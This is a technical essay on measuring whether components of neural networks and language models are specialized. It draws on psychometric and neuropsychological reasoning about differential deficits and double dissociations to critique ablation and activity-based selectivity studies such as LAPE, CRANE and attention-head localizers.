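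| Test | Variance | Reliability | Standard deviation of true scores | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.81 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.0 |

The patients appear to have an extra deficit of 2.5 points on test 1, even though both tests measure the same ability. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the observed scores gives 0.45 and 0.40. This corrects for the difference in variance but not the difference in reliability.

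Chapman and Chapman note that tests with high reliability and variance tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. The logistic curve is likewise steepest in the middle. Its slope at accuracy P is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.045 at 95.3%, so the same small loss of ability lowers a score of 50% more than five times as much as a score of 95.3%.

The argument carries over to ablation almost term by term.

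| Clinical study | Ablation experiment |
|---|---|
| Healthy group | Intact model |
| Patient group | Ablated model |
| Test of the suspected deficit | Target set |
| Control test | Control set |
| General deficit | Loss of a generic contribution |
| Larger deficit on one test | Selectivity |

A component that is only generally important will therefore look specialized for whichever task has more discriminating power. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, add that an apparent difference in one ability may come from a difference in a more general or less general one. Heads that appear to perform arithmetic might instead read numbers wherever they occur, and a control set of ordinary prose with few numbers would not reveal this.

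### Matching the tasks

Chapman and Chapman proposed in 1973 that researchers match the two tasks before comparing deficits. The tasks should have the same reliability and distribution of total scores, and their items should have the same mean, variance and distribution of difficulty. They advised matching the tasks using only healthy people, so that the deficit under study doesn't influence the choice of items. For an ablation, this means matching on the intact model, for example by pairing each arithmetic answer with a word of ordinary text to which the intact model gave the same probability.

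Matching the control set to the target set on average score alone is not enough, because the same damage can still lower the two scores by different amounts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each target question correctly, losing one logit on every question lowers its score by 23.1 percentage points. A control set in which half the questions have a 99.9% chance and half have a 0.1% chance also averages 50%, but the same loss lowers its score by only about 0.1 points.

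Matching two tasks on difficulty can change the abilities they measure. To raise a model's accuracy on multiplication to its accuracy on general knowledge, an experimenter might remove the problems with large numbers. The model may have memorized the answers to the remaining problems, in which case the matched test would measure recall instead of calculation. Making the general-knowledge control harder can also cause a problem. If the harder questions involve dates and quantities, the control may also test the model's ability to work with numbers.

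Checking whether two tasks have been matched successfully is also hard. In 1978 Chapman and Chapman suggested true-score variance as a measure of discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) reports simulations of two groups taking tests that varied in difficulty, reliability, variance and length. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in the simulated ability scores, and how well it worked depended on the other properties of the test. Two tasks with equal true-score variance may therefore respond differently to the same damage.

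Even a direct check of discriminating power can leave it unclear whether two tasks are equally sensitive. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* reports average discriminating power of 33.36 for verbal memory tasks and 49.25 for spatial ones, and concludes that sensitivity did not differ because the gap was not statistically significant. But the spatial figure is 48% higher, and the test statistic (t = 1.92 with 23 degrees of freedom) was close to the usual threshold, so this is poor evidence that the tasks were equally sensitive.

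Psychologists estimate true-score variance from differences between people, but an ablation usually involves a single model, and the spread of that model's scores across questions is a different quantity. An experimenter could instead test many models, or damage one model at random to different degrees and record how quickly each task's score falls. The second method measures sensitivity to damage directly, but random damage may not resemble the loss of a particular generic component.

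### Floors and ceilings

A test on which everyone gets the same score cannot discriminate between the people who take it. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* describes floor and ceiling effects as a milder form of this problem, because they restrict the range of scores. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard these effects as the visible symptom of the general scale problem. Floor and ceiling effects correspond to the flat ends of the logistic curve.

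A control task near its ceiling hides generic damage and makes a component look selective, while a target task near its floor hides the damage the experimenter is looking for. GPT-2 small has one task at each extreme, with 0% on addition and 99.5% on copying. On 200 questions, a loss of one logit at 99.5% accuracy would raise the expected number of mistakes from 1 to 2.7, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. The same loss at 50% accuracy would add about 46 mistakes.

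Log-probability solves only part of this problem. It has no lower limit, so it can register damage to GPT-2 small's addition, but it has an upper limit of 0 nats, reached when the correct answer has a probability of 100%. The same one-logit loss lowers log-probability by very different amounts depending on the correct answer's starting probability.

| Probability before | Probability after | Drop in points | Damage in nats |
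|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.62 |
| 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 0.08 |
| 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 | 0.009 |

The 50% task looks the most damaged in percentage points, but the 1% task does in nats, and damage to the 99.5% task is still nearly invisible. Switching from accuracy to log-probability therefore favors targets on which the model was already unsure. A few extreme cases can also strongly affect an average in nats. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of one answer in a hundred by 20 nats and leaves the others unchanged, the average damage is 0.2 nats, the same as if every answer had lost 18% of its probability.

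### Comparing two lesions on the same task

All these problems come from comparing a drop on one task with a drop on another. The alternative is to compare two lesions on the same task, and then on a second task. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces this approach to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 proposed the double dissociation as a test of whether damage to the temporal lobes impairs vision specifically. To show that it does, a second lesion elsewhere in the brain would have to impair discrimination by touch but spare vision.

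Davies distinguishes two definitions that are easy to confuse. The first compares tasks within each patient and requires patient A to do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B to do the reverse. The second compares patients within each task and requires A to do better than B on task 1 and worse than B on task 2. Only the second avoids the scale problem, as three hypothetical sets of heads show.

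| Heads removed | Damage on arithmetic | Damage on code |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.90 |

P and Q have opposite selectivities. P does 0.20 more damage to arithmetic than to code, and Q does 0.10 more damage to code than to arithmetic. But removing P does more damage than removing Q on both tasks, so both sets could contribute to one resource that both tasks need, with P contributing more. This would happen if arithmetic performance changed little after a small loss of the resource and then fell sharply, while code performance fell steadily. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact.

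P and R form a double dissociation in the stronger sense. Removing P hurts arithmetic more than removing R does, and removing R hurts code more than removing P does. A single resource that helps both tasks cannot explain this, because whichever removal took away more of it would hurt both tasks at least as much as the other removal.

This pattern does not depend on the units. Tripling every damage on code would raise P's code damage to 0.90 and turn its selectivity from +0.20 to −0.40, so P would no longer look like a set of arithmetic heads. But R's code damage would rise to 2.70, still larger than P's. The same holds for any order-preserving change to either task's scale, even if the two changes differ, because the pattern depends only on which lesion leaves the lower score on each task.

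For the same reason, a floor or ceiling can hide a double dissociation by making two scores equal, but it cannot create one. Random error can create one, so the comparison within each of the two tasks needs statistical support.

The guarantee covers rescaling a task's overall score, such as converting average loss to perplexity, but not switching between measures that average over questions differently. Changing from accuracy to log-probability can therefore reverse which of two ablations looks worse. For example, one ablation might leave a model with probabilities of 90% and 1% on two answers, while another leaves it with 40% on both. The first has the higher average probability (45.5% against 40%) but the lower average log-probability (−2.36 against −0.92).

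The second lesion can remove random heads instead of targeting another domain. After measuring the damage from removing a set of supposed arithmetic heads, an experimenter can remove more and more random heads instead, until code performance drops further than it did under the first lesion. If arithmetic performance still drops less than it did under the first lesion, the two lesions form a double dissociation, which arithmetic's general fragility cannot explain. With many domains, the experimenter can make the same comparisons down the columns of a damage matrix.

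Ablation suits this method better than brain damage does. Davies explains that inferences from patients assume that healthy minds have the same structure, and that an injury removes components without creating new ones. An experimenter can make both lesions in copies of the same network and keep all other weights fixed.

### When one process is enough

Ruling out a single process requires an assumption about how that process affects each task. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* analyzes the case where scores on two tasks depend on one process. A double dissociation rules out this single-process explanation if more of the process never hurts performance on either task, but not if it helps on one task and hurts on the other.

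Networks can violate this assumption, since removing some heads improves performance. For example, a group of heads that discourages repetition might help with arithmetic but interfere with copying. Removing many of these heads would hurt arithmetic more than removing a few, but it would also improve copying more. The two lesions would form a double dissociation even though they differ only in how much of one process they remove.

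Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They proposed a stricter test, called reversed association, which requires scores on the two tasks to move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. The three sets of heads in the table pass this test. Going from Q to P increases the damage on both tasks, while going from P to R reduces the damage on arithmetic and increases it on code. A single process can't produce both changes if each task's score always rises or always falls as that process increases.

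Reversed association is evidence for at least two processes, but not evidence that they are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which the pattern can appear even though one process completely determines the other.

### Double dissociations without modules

The best-known objection comes from a network that had no separate parts for reading concrete and abstract words. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a model that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections produces a first approximation of a word's meaning from its spelling, and a second set, which runs in a loop, refines it. Both sets process every word, but the loop helps more with concrete words because the network represents them with more features of meaning than abstract ones.

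As Davies recounts, removing 20% of the connections on the direct path of Plaut's network severely impaired its reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the loop had a larger effect on concrete words. Patients show a similar contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. Plaut's network produces this contrast without separate modules for abstract and concrete words, which would be the obvious explanation.

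Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mainly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different work, and each type of word depends on them to a different degree. On this reading, the double dissociation correctly shows that the network divides its labor, but it would be a mistake to name the parts after the words they affect most. A researcher who finds some heads that matter more for arithmetic and others that matter more for code should be equally cautious about naming them, since the real division might be between short and long texts, or between copying and combining information.

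Other critics have produced double dissociations by damaging a single set of connections at random. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, trained ten simple networks to map the spellings of 80 words to their meanings. They copied each network ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

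However, Malharin and colleagues used the weaker of Davies's two definitions, comparing the two kinds of word within each network. They measured error as the distance between the correct meaning and the one the network produced, so their double dissociations assume that a given distance is as serious for abstract words as for concrete words, which have more features.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes double dissociations to chance, treating them as the two tails of a bell curve of the effects of random damage. Davies describes a later test of this idea by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then lesioned it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of its connections each time. By a strict criterion, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the reverse.

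Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation in this network at about 1.3 in a million, which is roughly the chance of drawing two such opposite lesions at random. What matters is how this compares with the probability in a network that has two separate routes:

P(two routes | DD) / P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) / P(DD | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

DD is the observed double dissociation. If it is more likely with two routes than with one, observing it raises the odds of two routes, even though one route could also have produced it. Davies therefore treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence for the best available explanation, not as a proof that a single counterexample could overturn.

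But the figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two lesions drawn at random. The 13,720 lesions form about 94 million pairs, and 126 of those pairs are double dissociations, so a researcher who searched every pair would find some. The evidence is much stronger if the researcher chooses the two lesions first and then tests them on new examples.

Bullinaria also warns that in a small network, a single neuron can have such a large effect that it acts as a module by itself. In simulations with regular and irregular items, random damage to small networks produced dissociations in both directions. In larger networks, damage no longer impaired regular items more than irregular ones. Avoiding the artefact sometimes took tens or hundreds of times as many neurons as the task required. Large language models have many more neurons, but a few neurons or weights can still have enormous effects, so size alone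 does not rule the problem out.

A large, fully distributed network can still produce a double dissociation under special conditions. Bullinaria trained one with 100 hidden neurons on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, showing it the irregular items about 30 times as often. At this ratio, the benefit of frequent practice roughly balanced the benefit of regularity. Removing neurons and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, and the right amount of each produced a double dissociation. An experimenter can guard against this by using the same kind of lesion for both domains, instead of comparing the removal of whole heads with the removal of individual weights, for example.

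Even a reliable double dissociation need not reveal a boundary between parts. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different places, one who can see at 9 degrees from the center of vision but not at 15, and one with the reverse problem. The cells for both positions belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so it would be odd to call them separate systems. Components of a language model could likewise differ gradually in how much they contribute to arithmetic and code. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover the structure of a mind, and that each case needs other evidence too.

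The absence of a double dissociation also doesn't show that a network lacks specialized parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the systematic lesioning of a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically fail to reveal its modules. In a network, two separate modules might both depend on an earlier component, or one might take over when the other fails.

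## Selectivity measured from activity, checked by ablation

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each component or set of components tested. Recording activity takes much less compute, because one pass over some text shows how every component responds to it. Many researchers therefore look for components that respond more to one domain than to others and treat this as a sign of specialization. Whether the model depends on those components is a separate question, which researchers first tested on image classifiers.

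### Class selectivity in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They applied it to units, meaning single neurons or, in networks that slide filters across an image, the whole output of one filter. For each unit they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

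where μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. Activity in these networks is never negative, so the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit with an average activity of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

They then set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's index with the resulting rise in loss. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a larger one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly reports that in ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, removing units in order from most to least selective hurt accuracy less than removing them in random order.

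These experiments measured damage averaged over all classes, which mostly reflects generic importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage to each class separately. One unit in a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the overall average by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

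Across units, class selectivity predicted overall damage poorly but predicted the largest drop in any one class well. The two studies are therefore compatible, since removing a specialized unit should do little damage on average. However, the largest of 365 drops is partly due to chance. The test set had 200 images per class, so the 23-point drop amounts to 46 images, too many to dismiss as noise. Zhou and colleagues also used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with only 50 test images per class, so a 10-point drop there is just five images.

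Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out two limits of removing single units. Another unit may do the same job and hide the loss, and removing units from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Researchers can test the latter by adding the average selectivity index to the training objective, with a coefficient that rewards or penalizes it. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, cite training against selectivity as part of the evidence that performance does not consistently depend on selective units.

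### Why the size of the response matters

Hayne and colleagues removed groups of units instead of single units. They first split each layer's units into four bands by the difference between a unit's average activity on a target class and on other classes. They then split each band into four by average activity on all images, giving 16 groups of equal size. After removing a group, they counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

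In AlexNet, an early image classifier, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did far more damage than removing its neighbors. In one layer, removing this group pushed the correct answer for bookcases down almost 300 places in the network's ranking. Removing the equivalent group also did the most damage in three other networks, though in two of them other groups mattered as well.

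The selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used cannot distinguish weak responses from strong ones. It takes the difference between a unit's average activity on its preferred class and its average on the other classes, then divides by the sum of the two averages, so the size of the response cancels out. A unit that averages 0.02 on one class and 0 on the others gets a perfect score of 1, even though setting it to zero usually changes almost nothing. A unit with averages of 5 and 2 gets only 0.43.

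Hayne and colleagues also trained probes to recognize the target class from each group. Probes did well both on groups that responded more to the target than to other classes and on groups that responded less to it, but removing the groups that responded less had no effect. A group can therefore carry information about a class even if the network does not need that information to recognize the class.

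However, the ranking measure covers only images of the target class, so the damage from removing very active units may partly reflect generic importance.

### Neurons that fire for one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, applied the same approach to language models. They ran LLaMA-2, BLOOM and other models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron they recorded p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k on which its activation was above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is

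LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

The entropy is low when a neuron fires mainly in one or two languages. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them scores ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75.

A neuron that fires on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of others also scores 0.75, so LAPE, like the class selectivity index, ignores a neuron's overall level of activity. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those whose firing rate exceeded a threshold in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5% of tokens. This excludes neurons that rarely fire, but not those that fire often but weakly.

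A neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes. In LLaMA-2 70B, about 23,000 selected neurons had roughly 34,500 language labels, an average of 1.5 each. The selection also depends on arbitrary thresholds. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, calls the method highly sensitive to them.

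Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero, and perplexity rose mainly in that language. They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. The table gives the resulting drops in grade.

| Neurons removed | Drop in their own language | Largest drop in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
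| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 1.09 (Chinese) |

Removing random neurons changed no grade by more than 0.26, so the selected neurons matter. But for three of the six sets, removal hurt another language slightly more than the set's own. The difference is small enough to be noise, so these sets are best described as doing equal damage to two languages.

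Comparing different removals on the same language gives a more favorable result. Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were removed, so any two sets form a double dissociation in the stronger sense. Some of these dissociations are fragile. French answers, for example, scored 2.50 without the French neurons and 2.57 without the Spanish ones. Still, the overall pattern suggests that the sets differ in which languages they matter for, even though most matter for several.

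The labels may also be too specific. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, and Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the languages share characters. If so, some of these neurons might respond to a script rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) investigates this possibility with the same entropy score.

### CRANE and LangSpec-F1

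A neuron adds its outgoing weights, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. LAPE ignores both the weights and the size of the activation, so it can select a neuron that fires almost exclusively on Vietnamese text but has little effect on the output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) makes a similar objection and selects neurons by relevance instead. It computes relevance by working backward from the model's output score, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it and keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

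They repeat this for many texts in each language and compute the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

R is a neuron's relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R across texts. Kurtosis is high when relevance is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language relative to other languages. But multiplying all of a neuron's relevance values by 100 leaves its kurtosis unchanged, so this step again discards the size of the relevance values.

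Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and tested it on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They scored each removal with a new metric, LangSpec-F1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

precision = Δt / (Δt + Δo)

recall = Δt / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here Δt is the drop in accuracy on the target language, Δo is the largest drop on any other language, and S is the intact model's accuracy on the target language. Negative drops count as zero.

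The Vietnamese neurons produced the highest score on these questions. Removing them lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, from 37.2% to 22.3%, and English accuracy by 10.6 points, from 45.8% to 35.2%. Precision is 14.9 / 25.5, or 0.58, and recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.475. The two drops differ by only 4.3 points.

Substituting the definitions of precision and recall into the formula shows why the score is so high:

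LangSpec-F1 = 2Δt / (Δt + Δo + S)

A removal that reduces accuracy on two languages from the same value S to zero scores 2S / 3S, or 0.67, although it is not selective. A removal that reduces accuracy on the target language by a tenth and leaves every other language unchanged scores only 0.18. The metric therefore gives more weight to the size of the damage than to its selectivity.

The table below gives the full results, with drops in percentage points. The last column is the drop in the target language minus the largest drop in any other language; negative drops are not set to zero.

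| Method and target | English drop | Chinese drop | Vietnamese drop | LangSpec-F1 | Target minus worst other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −1.2 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 | 0.7 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 | −2.0 |
| Random, English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.4 |
| Random, Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 | 1.0 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 | −0.8 |
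| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 | 1.9 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 | −2.2 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 | 4.3 |

Random neurons outscored LAPE's neurons for all three languages. Because random neurons aren't chosen for any language, their scores show how high LangSpec-F1 can get from damage alone. CRANE's Chinese neurons also scored lower than random ones (0.078 against 0.153), although Le and Li write that CRANE beats the random baseline in every setting. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese.

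Some of these accuracies are also close to chance. All three tests offer four answers per question, so guessing gives about 25%. The intact model scored 12.2 points above that in Vietnamese, 20.8 in English and 9.7 in Chinese. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons eliminated the whole Vietnamese margin, but also 67% of the Chinese margin and 51% of the English one.

The tests also differ in content. The Vietnamese questions test reading comprehension, while the English and Chinese ones test broad academic knowledge. Neurons that help the model use a passage of text could therefore look specific to Vietnamese. The reading test, Belebele, has parallel versions in 122 language variants, so the same questions could have served for all three languages.

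Testing the same neurons in the chat version of the model gives better evidence. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The Vietnamese drop is 9.1 points larger than the English one, more than twice the corresponding gap in the base model, and the ratio is 4.1 instead of 1.4. LangSpec-F1 is nevertheless lower than in the base model, at 0.432, because the Vietnamese drop is smaller.

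Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the average grade of the base model's free answers by 1.1 in English and 0.2 in Vietnamese. This difference doesn't show that the neurons specialize in English, because the intact model's Vietnamese answers averaged only 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, so their average could fall by at most 0.9.

### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran this test, called a localizer, on language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words. They treated each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.

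They ranked the units by a t-statistic:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

The m terms are a unit's average responses to sentences and non-words, and the s terms are the standard deviations of those responses. A high t means the difference between the averages is large relative to the variation between examples. Multiplying all of a unit's responses by 10 leaves t unchanged, so this score does not reflect the size of the responses either.

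AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top-ranked units from ten models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still gave the usual ending when random units were removed.

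To show that units are specialized, removing them must impair the target task more than removing random units does, and it must also spare a control task. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their ablated models cannot do any task presented in words. The selected units respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but this evidence comes from activity rather than ablation.

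*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) proposes a different explanation. A few entries of a model's internal vectors can have unusual values that later layers rely on. The localizer may select these outliers, and setting them to zero would then disrupt the model whether or not they are related to language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other abilities. They compared hard with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for understanding other minds. Removing the selected units had the predicted effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for understanding other minds. The success of this kind of activity score therefore varied widely with the ability and the model.

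### Heads chosen by what they attend to

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) score an attention head by what it adds to the residual stream. A language model has an output vector for each token, and moving the stream in that vector's direction makes the token more probable. To find heads that produce country names, they measured the share of the variation in each head's output that a combination of the country names' vectors could reproduce.

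They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs in Mistral 7B. With eight or more heads reversed, performance fell noticeably on trivia questions whose answer was a country and more gradually on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. A simpler score with the same purpose, the average boost that a head's output gave to country names, selected heads that mattered equally for both kinds of question.

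A more common approach scores heads by where they attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested it on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each:

- In indirect-object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary".
- In the greater-than task, it completes the end year of an event with a year later than the start.
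- In the successor task, it continues a sequence such as the days of the week.
- In variable binding, it reads where two people live and recalls the city of one of them.

For each task, Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly to the position the task seemed to require. In the greater-than task, this was the position of the start year. Indirect-object identification had two such positions, those of the correct name and the repeated name. Xu then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and compared the damage with that from doing the same to five random heads in the same layers. In most cases, the damage from random heads was averaged over ten draws.

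The table gives the damage in percentage points, first for the selected heads and then for random ones. Negative numbers mean that accuracy improved.

| Pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the correct name | −7 / −2.7 | 17 / 9.6 | 18 / 0.5 |
| Attends to the repeated name | 33 / 4.4 | 32 / 6.6 | −1 / 10.6 |
| Greater-than | 69 / 0.0 | 1 / 0.0 | 5 / 0.0 |
| Successor | 38 / 21.0 | 81 / 57.5 | 2 / 21.3 |
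| Variable binding | −37 / 7.6 | 27 / −6.0 | 9 / about 6 |

Heads with the same attention pattern can be essential in one model and nearly irrelevant in another. Heads that attend to the start year are crucial to Pythia's greater-than performance, but removing them hardly affects OLMo's accuracy. Ablations also need random controls. On the successor task, removing OLMo's five selected heads causes an 81-point drop, but all five are in the first layer, where removing random heads is also very destructive, so much of the drop is not specific to the selected heads.

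Xu expresses some of these comparisons as ratios, including one of 34 for OLMoE's heads that attend to the correct name. The denominator of that ratio, the average damage from ablating random heads, is only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. But ablating the selected heads caused damage about 3.4 standard deviations above the random average, which is good evidence that they matter.

Pythia's heads for variable binding interfered with the task. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and less to the cities. When Xu excluded heads of that kind and selected five others, removing the new five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it ruled out the heads that the model used for the task.

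Removing heads without the task's pattern often did more damage than removing the heads selected for the task. Xu also removed previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy on indirect-object identification by 82 points. In OLMoE, it lowered accuracy on greater-than, successor and variable binding by 6, 58 and 38 points, more than removing the selected heads did. The groups differed in size, however. For greater-than in OLMoE, Xu removed eight previous-token heads but five selected ones, which may explain the small gap on that task.

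Removing the heads with a task's own pattern caused the largest drop in accuracy, and a clearly larger drop than removing random heads, in only three of the 12 combinations of task and model. Some effects don't show up in accuracy. OLMo answered 99.6% of greater-than questions correctly, and removing its selected heads changed few answers but substantially reduced its preference for correct years over incorrect ones. Heads that matter for a task are also not necessarily specialized for it, since OLMoE's previous-token heads were important for three tasks.

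### What activity scores are good for

The main advantage of activity scores is that they require much less computation than ablation. Tang and colleagues used 700 million tokens to score all 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. Removing each neuron in turn and running the model on their seven million test tokens would take about 16 trillion tokens, roughly 23,000 times as many. Activity scores can narrow millions of neurons to a list short enough for ablation. That list should account for response size and outgoing weights, since a component with a selective but tiny contribution is unlikely to matter.

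A shortlist will still miss components that respond to every domain but are essential to the target, such as Pythia's previous-token heads, so finding few important components on it is weak evidence that the model has none. Xu also recommends removing the heads on a shortlist one at a time, because a group can contain both heads that help and heads that interfere. Of the five heads selected for variable binding in OLMo, three helped, one interfered and one had almost no effect.

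Experimenters can also use activity to choose control tasks. The overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons suggests testing Japanese when removing Chinese neurons, and the bed unit's response suggests testing hotel rooms as well as bedrooms. These controls are more likely to reveal side effects than tasks on which the component is inactive.

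## Removing a few attention heads, and choosing the control tasks

An experimenter can also reduce the compute needed for ablation by removing many components in one run and working out afterwards which of them mattered. Bair and colleagues used this method to look for the attention heads behind mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. In several models, removing five heads destroyed much of one ability and left general performance almost unchanged. Whether those heads count as specialized depends largely on which tasks served as controls.

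### Finding heads from random groups

The obvious search removes each head in turn, keeps the one whose removal hurts most, and repeats with that head gone. Finding five heads this way among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead removed a different random group of heads in each evaluation and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 questions. They assumed that

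y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the accuracies, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, and Φ is a table of zeros and ones that records which heads each run removed. The unknown x lists the change in accuracy due to each head, and ε is noise.

With 100 runs and 1,024 unknowns, infinitely many values of x fit the data equally well. A method called the Lasso chooses among them by minimizing

(1 / 2M) Σ (measured accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ Σ |x_j|

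where M is the number of runs. The second term penalizes every effect in proportion to its size, which pushes most effects to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative remaining values are the candidates.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the task (sparsity) and that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone (additivity). When both assumptions hold, the number of runs needed grows only as k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads.

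For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, each run removed about 20 heads (2%), so 100 runs removed each head only about twice. The probability that a run removes a given pair of heads together is about 0.0004, which gives an expected 0.04 such runs in 100. The search is therefore very unlikely to find heads that can compensate for each other, like the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found to matter only jointly.

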